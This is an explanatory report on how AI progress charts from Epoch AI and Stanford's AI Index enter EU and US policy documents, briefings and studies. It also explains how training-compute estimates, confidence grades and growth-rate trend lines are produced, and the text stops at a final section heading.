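# How AI progress charts from Epoch AI and the AI Index enter legislation, testimony and government reports

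## The trackers, their charts and the official documents that use them

AI progress charts show how much computation developers use to train AI models, how much that training costs, and how well the models do on standard tests. Many of the charts that governments use come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, and the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University. Government studies, testimony to legislatures and official explanations of the law use their numbers, often in shortened form.

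The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general models, and it uses the amount of computation in a model's training as a first sign of which models those are. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, had outside experts examine where to set the computation threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the resulting study, recommended raising it tenfold. Three of the study's figures come directly from Epoch AI, and a fourth, which projects how many models would cross the existing threshold, is built from Epoch AI's data. Jaime Sevilla, one of the four authors, is Epoch AI's director.

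### Who runs and pays for the trackers

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered data on machine-learning models. They founded the organisation after the success of their 2022 paper on trends in training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. It became an independent nonprofit with its own board in early 2025. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) reported having 21 full-time staff, raising $10.3 million and spending $5 million.

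Most of Epoch AI's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from it totaling about $48 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other donations listed with amounts total a little over $2 million. Epoch AI also sells research and advice. Its clients include the EU AI Office (the Commission body that oversees the rules on general-purpose models), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the AI Index itself. It has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose models its charts compare.

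Epoch AI says that it does not lobby or make policy recommendations. As an example of what it would do, it says it might estimate how many developers a compute threshold would affect and point out that keeping the number small means raising the threshold. The Commission study's argument is very similar, but the study ends with a recommendation. Erben and colleagues note, though, that an author's organisation does not necessarily endorse the study.

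Epoch AI publishes a new chart roughly every week. In 2025 it published 38 "data insights", short posts each built around one graph, and its *Data Insights* page lists five for October 2026. It also keeps adding models to its databases, so a figure in a government report can be out of date by the time the report comes out.

The AI Index comes out less often and covers more subjects. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) has published nine editions since 2017, the latest in April 2026, with chapters on subjects ranging from patents to medicine. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International as co-chairs of the steering committee, and Sha Sajadieh of Stanford as editor-in-chief. The committee's industry members include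 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index* tells prospective donors that the institute depends on philanthropy. Stanford HAI listed Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy and the data firm Quid as supporting partners for an earlier edition. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Index* records only one small grant, of $78,000 in September 2021, but the foundation has supported both the AI Index and Epoch AI.

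Epoch AI and the AI Index share a funder, and the AI Index also takes its training compute figures from Epoch AI instead of gathering its own. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the chapter that covers compute, uses a copy of Epoch AI's database from 12 February 2026 and credits Epoch AI on its compute charts. An official who cites both trackers for the growth of training compute is therefore citing the same dataset twice.

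Charts that reuse Epoch AI's data also reflect its choice of models. Epoch AI tracks more than 3,700 models and marks some as notable. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, a notable model meets at least one of five criteria: it improved on the state of the art, drew many citations, had over a million monthly users, mattered historically or cost more than a million dollars to train. Stanford HAI warns that the result is not a census of AI models, and that readers should treat trends as patterns within the dataset.

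### Training compute, FLOP and the logarithmic axis

A training-compute chart plots each model's publication date on the horizontal axis and the total number of calculations used to train it on the vertical axis.

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a decimal point. Calculating 2.5 × 4.1 + 3.0 takes two FLOP. Training a large model takes so many that people write the total as a power of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Erben and colleagues put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, at close to 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, a single H100 would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand of them, running at a more realistic 40% of peak, would need about a month.

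Exponents are easy to misread. 10^26 looks like a near neighbour of 10^25 and is ten times as large.

The numbers span many powers of ten, so the trackers plot them on a logarithmic axis. Each step on this axis multiplies the value by the same amount (1, 10, 100) instead of adding the same amount (1, 2, 3). Suppose training compute grows fivefold every year, which is about the rate that Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Starting from 1 unit, compute would reach 5 the next year, then 25, 125 and 625. These five points form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary axis the early ones lie almost flat along the bottom and the last is far above them. A reader who misses the axis label can mistake this accelerating growth for slow, steady growth.

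The same axis makes errors look small. Developers often do not disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from public information. Even for estimates in its "confident" class, the 90% interval runs from a third of the stated value to three times it. For a model estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the interval runs from about 0.7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25. This is only about half a step either way on the chart, but it can matter a great deal in law because the interval includes the legal threshold of 10^25.

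Two details of the AI Index's version are likely to mislead anyone who copies from it. Its compute charts use petaFLOP, units of 10^15 FLOP, so the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears at 10 billion on the axis. The chapter's overview also says "the computing power behind these models" grows 3.3 times a year. That figure is the growth in the combined capacity of the world's AI chips, not in compute per training run, which Epoch AI estimates is growing faster.

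### Training cost and benchmark scores

A training-cost chart plots the estimated cost of training, in US dollars, against the publication date or the model's name. The trackers overlap here too, since Epoch AI's list of clients includes a joint report with the AI Index on the cost of AI development. Cost figures spread easily because a legislator who doesn't know what 10^25 FLOP means can understand "tens of millions of euros" without explanation.

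Benchmark charts have the date on the horizontal axis and a test score on the vertical axis. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks given to every model. If it has 200 questions and a model gets 150 right, the score is 75%. Many charts add a human baseline, the score of people on the same tasks. The model's result can then be given as its own score or as a percentage of the baseline. If the baseline is 90%, the model in this example scores 75%, which is 83% of the human level.

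In one of the AI Index's most quotable lines, Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix real software faults, rose from 60% to nearly 100% "of meeting the human baseline" in a year. Without the quoted words, the line sounds as if the models solved almost every task.

Scores can also pool results from several models. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, 48 of them private. Epoch AI reported that models had solved 17 of the 48, or 35%, by January 2026. This figure counts a problem as solved if any model solved it, so no single model may have scored that high. To compare models across many tests, Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025. It combines at least four benchmark results per model into one number. Readers cannot convert the values on an ECI chart's vertical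 axis into a share of questions answered correctly.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which the law treats a model or its developer differently. Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other duties.

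Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, nearly four times the European threshold. If the threshold moved to 10^26, as they recommend, the model would fall well below it and the presumption would no longer apply.

The trackers' charts come closest to the law in compute thresholds, because the charts and the legal text use the same unit. Anyone can draw a horizontal line at 10^25 FLOP on a training-compute chart and count the models above it. The match alone does not show that lawmakers chose the number this way.

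### The official documents and what force they have

The documents in which tracker data appears range from binding law to the opinion of one witness.

A statute, such as the AI Act, binds everyone within its scope until the legislature changes it. Statutes do not normally contain charts, but a number or definition from a chart can enter one. The statute usually doesn't credit the source, so any claim about where the number or definition came from has to rest on other documents, such as drafts, explanatory notes and records of debate.

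An agency rule is also binding, but only within the powers a statute gives the agency. Agencies often have to explain their reasons in public, so their rules are a better place to look for a chart's influence. The nearest European equivalent is the delegated act, which the Commission can use to change the 10^25 figure without reopening the AI Act.

Officials also publish guidance that explains the law without changing it. In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission explains the 10^25 threshold and, citing Epoch AI, says that training a model of that size costs tens of millions of euros.

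Written testimony is a nonbinding statement that a witness submits to a legislative committee. The witness picks the charts, and the committee does not adopt them by printing them in its record.

A public body arranges and publishes a commissioned study, but the conclusions belong to the authors. According to the Joint Research Centre's disclaimer, the contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. It would be a misreading to cite the study as evidence that "the Commission wants 10^26", though an easy one to make because the Joint Research Centre's name is on the cover.

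The International AI Safety Report is harder to classify. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The UK's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat, but the writers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over the content. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out evidence for governments to use and makes no specific policy recommendations. A chart in the report may well affect a government's decision, but proof of that would have to come from the government itself.

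### Three grades of influence

Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions of its work in media and reports in 2025, and Stanford HAI says that high-level policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have referred to the AI Index. Mentions are a weak measure because they lump together very different uses, which are better separated into three grades.

Some documents cite a tracker's figure only as background, and nothing else in them depends on it. For example, removing the Commission's sentence on training cost would not change the threshold or the duties.

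*A chart supports an argument.* Erben and colleagues use their projection of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP to argue for raising that threshold. They reason that regulators can examine only so many models and that the number above the threshold may soon reach the hundreds. The argument depends heavily on the projection, which is very uncertain. Across the three dates it covers, the confidence intervals range from 25 to 2,007 models. The case for a higher threshold looks much weaker at the low end of that range.

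*A chart changes a decision.* This grade requires a document, preferably from the decision-makers, showing that they relied on the chart and that it changed what they chose. The threshold study had not reached this grade by the spring of 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. In the one official statement that goes further than a citation, the European Commission (2025) wrote that the expert work behind the threshold study and five others "informed" its guidelines on which providers have obligations under the Act. The notice does not specify which findings did so, or what the guidelines would have looked like without them.

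## How tracker data reaches the authors of official documents

Officials either copy a tracker's public charts or get data directly from its staff through briefings, consultations and joint drafting. Direct contact is harder to trace because often the only record is an agenda or a client's name, whereas a copied chart usually has a footnote.

### Briefings and boot camps

In late May 2025 the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit that organises educational trips for lawmakers, held a conference on AI in Málaga and Seville for members of the US Congress. Epoch AI counts the conference among its 2025 briefings. The Aspen Institute's *AI and America's Place in the World* (2025), filed with the House of Representatives, lists 21 House members as invitees and Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, as a speaker.

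Sevilla's session was about jobs. The other speaker was Jack Clark of Anthropic, who sits on the AI Index's steering committee, so both trackers had someone on the panel. A session on computing power and energy followed the next day, with different speakers. Sevilla was due to be available for individual talks with members a few hours after the jobs session, and training compute could easily have come up there. But the conference was off the record, and the organisers admitted no congressional staff, lobbyists or journalists. The filing is good evidence of access to members, but it doesn't connect any Epoch AI chart to anything they later wrote.

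Epoch AI says it also briefed Capitol Hill staff and the UK government's AI directorate in 2025, but gives no dates or subjects.

Stanford HAI has a more regular channel, the Congressional Boot Camp on AI, a three-day course for congressional staff on the Stanford campus. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024) used travel disclosures to count 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, split about evenly between the parties. The 2024 group included aides to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries. Stanford HAI's own *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) gives a figure of 25 for the first year.

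Stanford HAI's congressional boot camp is connected to the AI Index through its staff. Vanessa Parli, who moderated a session on the role of business, manages both the index and the institute's policy engagement. Daniel Zhang, who moderated the session on governance, was lead author of the 2021 and 2022 editions of the index. The course itself doesn't seem to be a presentation of the index. The agenda in Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has an hour on compute and chips but no session named after the index.

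Talks on other subjects can also include AI Index figures. For instance, Stanford HAI's account of the first boot camp describes a law professor's session about the public sector and, in that passage, cites the AI Index for the claim that less than 2% of new AI PhDs go into government. Speakers may use Epoch AI's data in the same way. Rishi Bommasani, a speaker on governance in 2026, had earlier told Epoch AI that he regularly uses its materials in his talks.

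In *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break*, Moore (2025) described how congressional staff spent part of their August recess at conferences and on company tours with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX, and criticized such privately sponsored trips for letting lobbyists and executives present their industry's case. The 2026 boot camp was a university course rather than a company tour, but its agenda also included Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of its two experts on compute and chips also advised the chipmaker TSMC, with the title of chief scientist.

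The AI Index team briefs federal agencies. At a Washington event for the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI's executive director, Russell Wald, said the team had briefed agencies that morning. He also said the institute had trained more than 8,000 civil servants in a programme with the General Services Administration, according to the transcript in the Brookings Institution's *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026).

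### Paid advice and help with official texts

Epoch AI's consulting business gives public bodies direct access to its researchers. *Work with our experts* lists technical briefings, commissioned research and a retainer service that answers questions within 24 hours. The table below compares Epoch AI's reported work for public bodies with its current list of funders and clients in *Our funding*. The entry for the Joint Research Centre comes from Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*.

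| Public body | Work that Epoch AI reports | On the client list? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Paid consultations in 2025 and technical consultations in 2026 | Yes, for 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Paid consultations in 2025 | Not by name |
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations in 2024/25 | Yes |
| UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency | A data insight on generations of AI chips, 2025 | Yes |
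| European Joint Research Centre | Consultations in 2024 | No |

The gaps in the list may have ordinary explanations. The AI Security Institute is part of the science department, so the department's entry might cover it, and the list can leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch AI doesn't say whether the Joint Research Centre paid for its consultations.

The research agency's entry shows that a government can commission the work that leads to a public chart. Sevilla explains in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that clients for this kind of data work get a short private report on their strategic questions, while Epoch AI publishes the data it collected for the work. An official who later finds such a chart online may be looking at data collected to answer another official's question.

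The effect of the consultations on policy is mostly unknown. Sevilla writes that Epoch AI has worked repeatedly with the UK science department "to inform their policy decisions", but names none of the decisions. In the same statement, Sevilla says that Epoch AI cannot "divulge details of upcoming regulation", which suggests that some clients have shared such details. Epoch AI's standard contract, *Consultation General Terms and Conditions*, requires both parties to keep each other's confidential information private. Such secrecy is normal in consulting, but it means that a government could rely heavily on Epoch AI's advice without any sign of it in the final text.

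Help with a document's text is easier to see when the contributor is named, as Sevilla is on the Joint Research Centre's threshold study. Epoch AI also says it contributed to the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, the earlier name of the International AI Safety Report, but does not specify how. Yoshua Bengio, who led the writing of that report, praises Epoch AI's "clarity and depth" in the same document.

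### Citing open data

Officials can use a tracker's data without meeting anyone who works there. Epoch AI reports that the US Congressional Budget Office discussed Epoch's study of whether AI training can keep growing until 2030. Epoch's list of notable mentions for 2025 includes a Federal Reserve research note on AI competition and the International Energy Agency's report *Energy and AI*.

Epoch AI and Our World in Data publish under the Creative Commons Attribution licence, so civil servants can reprint or adapt a chart without asking permission, as long as they credit the source. A report author on a deadline can use a finished chart straight away, whereas a spreadsheet of model estimates would need an analyst. Epoch AI says its Data Insights are "centered around a key graph and takeaway" and meant to be citable because its audience is busy.

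The AI Index has a similar appeal. At the Brookings Institution event, David Wessel, who directs a centre there on fiscal and monetary policy, praised the highlights at the start of each chapter and said that nobody could read all the underlying papers. These one-line takeaways are useful, but they are also the part most likely to be repeated without the confidence interval or the note on which models count.

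Tracker data also reaches policymakers through think tanks. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German policy organisation, told Epoch AI that a report on Germany's computing strategy had relied heavily on Epoch's database of AI computing clusters, and that the report had informed conversations with senior policymakers. If one of those policymakers later quotes a figure from the report, the footnote may well name the think tank rather than Epoch AI.

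### What changes in Our World in Data's version

Our World in Data, a website that publishes free charts on global problems, is probably the most convenient intermediary. It charts Epoch AI's data under its own titles. Epoch AI's "Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning" becomes *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025), and "Tracking Compute-Intensive AI Models" becomes *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2025). The new titles are easier to understand, but "large-scale" still needs a definition. Epoch AI's cutoff is 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, so the count also includes models below the EU threshold.

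The version by domain still credits Epoch AI and adds a plain explanation of a FLOP. It gives compute in petaFLOP, the unit that makes the AI Index's charts awkward to compare with legal thresholds. It reduces the description of uncertainty to a general remark that the values come from the AI literature, "albeit with some uncertainty".

The chart's notes don't separate the figures that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated. A model whose developer reported using 2 × 10^25 FLOP appears at the same height as one for which Epoch AI estimated that figure. The first is clearly above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the true value for the second could be below it.

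Our World in Data's newer chart, *Computation used to train notable AI models* (2026), restores the distinction by using colour to show whether the developer reported a model's compute or Epoch AI estimated it. It also returns to plain FLOP. Copies of the older chart still lack the distinction, and a black-and-white printout of the new one could lose it again.

Our World in Data also supplies the credit line "Epoch AI (2025) – with major processing by Our World in Data", where "processing" can mean something as simple as converting units. If an author shortens the credit to "Our World in Data", the chart appears to come from a third source alongside Epoch AI and the AI Index, even though all three draw on the same dataset.

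### How far to trust the evidence

Most figures on how often officials use the trackers come from the tracker organizations themselves, and they are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI reported more than 200 notable mentions in media and reports for 2024. A year later it said its 107 mentions for 2025 were double the 2024 figure, which would put 2024 at about 54. The earlier number may have been a running total, or Epoch AI may have tightened its definition, but neither impact report explains the difference. Both counts also combine newspapers with government documents. Of the four 2025 mentions that Epoch AI highlights, two come from public bodies, and the others are in a *Financial Times* article and *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop.

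The 2025 impact report includes testimonials from ten people about how they use Epoch AI's work, and none of them lists a government job. One works for Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's largest funder, and another for Google DeepMind, an Epoch AI client. The testimonials are useful evidence about think tanks and researchers but weak evidence about governments.

Travel disclosures are better evidence because US ethics rules require them and outsiders can check them. They show who could have heard what and on which day. The equivalent for the British and European consultations would be a contract or meeting record from the government's side.

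### Trusted sources and overlapping roles

There is a good case for relying on a few trusted sources. Sevilla argues in *What is Epoch?* that, by default, people inside AI companies hold most of the information about AI, while policymakers get a limited and delayed view. Wald told the Brookings Institution audience about elected officials who had learned about AI from someone's Substack newsletter "with no proper citation, no real validation". A public database with visible methods is a much better source. If opponents in a debate accept the same figures, they can spend their time discussing what to do. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch AI that all camps trust it highly, at least in federal policy circles in Washington.

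People who share the same figures still have to decide which ones matter, however. Wald recalled that people in AI policy spent an enormous amount of time in 2023 and 2024 debating whether a compute threshold should be 10^24 or 10^26, and that by April 2026 they hardly discussed it.

The drawback is that the same few people fill several roles. Epoch AI advises the EU AI Office, Epoch AI's director co-wrote the threshold study for the Commission's science service, and the Commission cites Epoch AI in its own guidance. None of this is improper, and governments have good reason to hire the people who know the data best. But if Epoch AI's estimates are systematically wrong, its advice, the study and the guidance will probably all repeat the error, and officials may have trouble finding a second opinion.

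Stanford HAI, which publishes the AI Index, wants more public money for university research, and the boot camp's welcome letter tells congressional staff that lasting American leadership in AI depends on it. The AI Index's finding that industry produces about 90% of frontier models helps that argument. HAI's stake in how Congress responds doesn't make the finding inaccurate. Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations, but according to *Our funding* it invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks.

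Epoch AI responds to such concerns by naming donors who gave $70,000 or more, listing its larger clients and reporting its stock holdings, which is a lot more than many consultancies reveal. It says it looks for partners who leave it full editorial control over anything publishable, and prefers work it can release, with exceptions for sensitive government consultations. Its openness comes partly from experience. OpenAI funded its FrontierMath benchmark, and Sevilla has said it was a mistake to tell only the contributors who asked.

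Epoch AI's disclosure of its income from governments is still incomplete. It lists amounts for most donations but none for clients, so outsiders can't work out how much it earns from public bodies. Someone reading a government report sees only the chart and its credit line, and would have to visit Epoch AI's website to learn that the government may also be a client.

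## How training-compute estimates and trend lines are made

Most points on a training-compute chart are Epoch AI's estimates, and the growth rate officials quote is the slope of a line through them. When a developer reports a model's total training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise, it usually estimates the total from either the size of the model and its training data or the chips and time used to train it.

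### Counting operations

A language model is built from parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. The computer then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change. This costs about 4 FLOP per parameter, because it involves two calculations of roughly the same size as the forward pass: one carries the error back through the layers, and the other finds the adjustment to each parameter. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter for every token:

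training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The estimate is based on "active" parameters because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion of them for any one token, the correct figure is 40 billion. If the developer trains the model on the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the short formula is only about 6% too low.

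Most of the missing 6% is compute used by attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the same passage. Attention takes more compute as passages get longer. Meta used passages of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and passages of 131,000 tokens for only about 5% of it, so leaving attention out had little effect on the estimate. The formula would be less accurate for a model trained mainly on very long texts. It also needs changing for image models that apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture.

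### Counting chips and time

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues say it is usually 20% to 60%, and Epoch AI gives about 30% to 50% for large training runs.

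*Estimation*, a page of Epoch AI's database documentation, calculates the training compute of OpenAI's image model ImageGPT as an example. OpenAI disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, a chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. Multiplying these figures by the 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Epoch AI also had to assume how many bits the chips used to store each number. Halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's peak speed, so a wrong guess can double or halve the estimate.

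The training-compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B can be checked this way too. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is plausible because large training runs usually last two to four months. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the 67 days but not the utilisation would estimate 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP if they assumed 20% utilisation and 5.7 × 10^25 if they assumed 60%.

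Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because an outsider often has to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators. The two preferences are compatible because a regulator can ask the developer for its utilisation records, which the developer can share without revealing the model's design or dataset size.

### When the two methods agree

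Erben and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Jaime Sevilla and others found that the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, even when the estimator has to guess some inputs. Erben and colleagues' own comparison also shows similar results from both methods, but it covers only models whose developers disclosed enough information for both calculations.

That is good evidence that the arithmetic works for well-documented models, but much weaker evidence about closed models, where the figures for model size, amount of data and number of chips may all come from rumours. For those models, the two methods could even agree because both depend on the same mistaken leak.

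Sources also differ on what the total includes. Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and the compute used to train any existing model the developer built on. It records fine-tuning, the later adjustment of the model, in a separate column. Our World in Data describes the same figures as pretraining plus fine-tuning.

This discrepancy used to matter little. In an article on compute-based policy, Epoch AI notes that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now rely much more on later stages, such as training models to reason, which can use a lot of compute.

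### When a developer discloses nothing

If there is too little information for either method, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then reads off the compute at which each curve reaches the model's score. It tests the procedure by leaving out some scores and checking that the estimates remain reasonable. It may also adjust the result using what it knows about the developer's computing resources.

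Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two. They also tend to be too high for the most efficient developers. If a company has found a way to reach the same score with half the compute, a curve drawn from ordinary models will give roughly double the true figure. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by using models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, for example, it used only models that were about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more so. But it can't measure a closed model's efficiency directly, because that would require knowing the model's compute.

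Epoch AI gives each record one of three confidence grades, which it defines as 90% intervals. The table shows the interval for each grade around an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Grade | 90% interval | Range for 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 0.7 to 6 × 10^25 | Specific details from a reliable source |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 0.2 to 20 × 10^25 | Less reliable inputs, such as a detailed leak |
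| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 0.06 to 62 × 10^25 | A best guess, for example from similar models |

The last row describes OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold, based on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. The low end of the estimate's interval is about a fifteenth of the threshold.

Each grade covers training compute, parameter count and dataset size together, and reflects the least certain of the three. A model with a well-supported compute figure could be graded Speculative because its parameter count is a guess. At least one older version of Epoch AI's chart marked Speculative models with a small question mark. An official who redraws the chart from a spreadsheet has to add that warning again.

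Many models have no training-compute estimate. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, wrote that half of the models are missing from Our World in Data's version of the chart because researchers can't produce even a rough figure. Most of the missing models are frontier models. No developer has reported a figure for any of the leading models in Ritchie's timeline, and almost none of those from the past year has an estimate.

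### How old values change

Epoch AI edits existing records as well as adding new ones. Our World in Data warns in its notes that values labeled "Speculative" may change substantially as more information emerges. Each record has a "Last modified" field, according to Epoch AI's 2024 *Epoch Database Guide*, but that date doesn't show what the earlier value was.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* covers changes to the database's documentation and layout but lists no revised compute values. Its June 2024 entry records that Epoch AI redefined the confidence grades as 90% intervals, and the May 2025 entry records a clearer criterion for frontier models.

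An official chart may differ from today's database even if the official copied the number correctly, so checking it requires a copy of the data from the right date. Our World in Data archives dated versions of its chart pages, and the AI Index gives the date of the copy it used.

### From points to a trend line

To measure growth, Epoch AI chooses a group of models and a start date, then fits a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of their training compute. The slope gives the annual growth factor. If the logarithm rises by 0.7 a year, compute grows by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5.

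The widely used figure of "4-5x" a year comes from Epoch AI's 2024 article on the growth of training compute. The article contains several growth rates, because the rate depends on which models are included and when the trend line starts. All the periods in the table end in May 2024.

| Models | Start | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
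| Frontier models | 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Frontier models, with the AlphaGo models | 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| All notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

Frontier models here are those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release. Epoch AI's 2022 paper defined them differently and found slower growth, so two official documents can cite Epoch AI on "frontier models" but refer to different groups of models.

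AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind programs for playing Go, used most of their compute to simulate games. They used so much for their time that including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch AI leaves them out of its preferred fit because they are unusual examples of modern machine learning. That seems reasonable, but leaving out these two points raises the estimate of recent growth from 3.3 to 4.2 times a year.

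Language models initially used less training compute than the largest AI systems but caught up around 2020, so a trend line that begins in 2017 combines the catch-up with the growth that followed. If the catch-up is over, a forecast based on that line's growth rate of 9.5 times a year would be far too high.

The "4-5x" figure therefore summarizes several fits, and the article recommends it only tentatively. Epoch AI also tried lines with a bend or a jump, and a curve that keeps getting steeper. None of these fitted notable models as a group reliably better than a straight line, but a line that bends around 2018 fitted frontier models clearly better.

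The intervals come from a method called bootstrapping. Epoch AI drew 1,000 random samples from its set of models, with some models repeated and others left out, and refitted the line to each. The spread of the resulting slopes gives the interval. (The article's tables label the intervals 90%, but its note on method describes them as 80%.)

Random errors in individual estimates widen these intervals because they scatter the points. An error shared by all the recent estimates is more dangerous, since it tilts the line without scattering the points. Suppose the estimates were accurate in 2020 but had drifted to three times the true values by 2026. If the measured growth rate were 5 times a year, the true rate would be about 4.2, and the interval would not reflect the error.

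### Growth rates and doubling times

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 a year, with an interval of 4 to 6. The estimate is now based on the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest. The change probably makes little difference, since Epoch AI found similar slopes for the top 5, 10 and 15 models in a separate analysis of what drives the growth.

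Officials often prefer doubling times, which are easier to picture. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months, where ln is the natural logarithm. A growth factor of 4 gives a doubling time of 6.0 months, 4.5 gives 5.5 months, 5 gives 5.2 months, and 6, the top of the current interval, gives 4.6 months.

A document that says compute doubles "every six months" and one that says "every five months" may both be using the same estimate of "4-5x" growth a year. The difference compounds. After five years, compute would be about 1,000 times its starting level if it grew 4 times a year, and more than 3,000 times if it grew 5 times a year. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would take 20 months at the slower rate and 17 months at the faster one.

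Epoch AI's 2024 article tested its growth range of 4 to 5 times a year by projecting forward from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after training it with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the largest model would have used 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, in the middle of the projected range. The match is encouraging, but the test compares a projection with a Speculative estimate, not a figure from OpenAI.

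The estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, also falls within the projected range. Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest in its summary of known training runs. The same projection from GPT-3 gives 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP at the lower rate and 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP at the higher one.

### Anthropic's disclosure as a test

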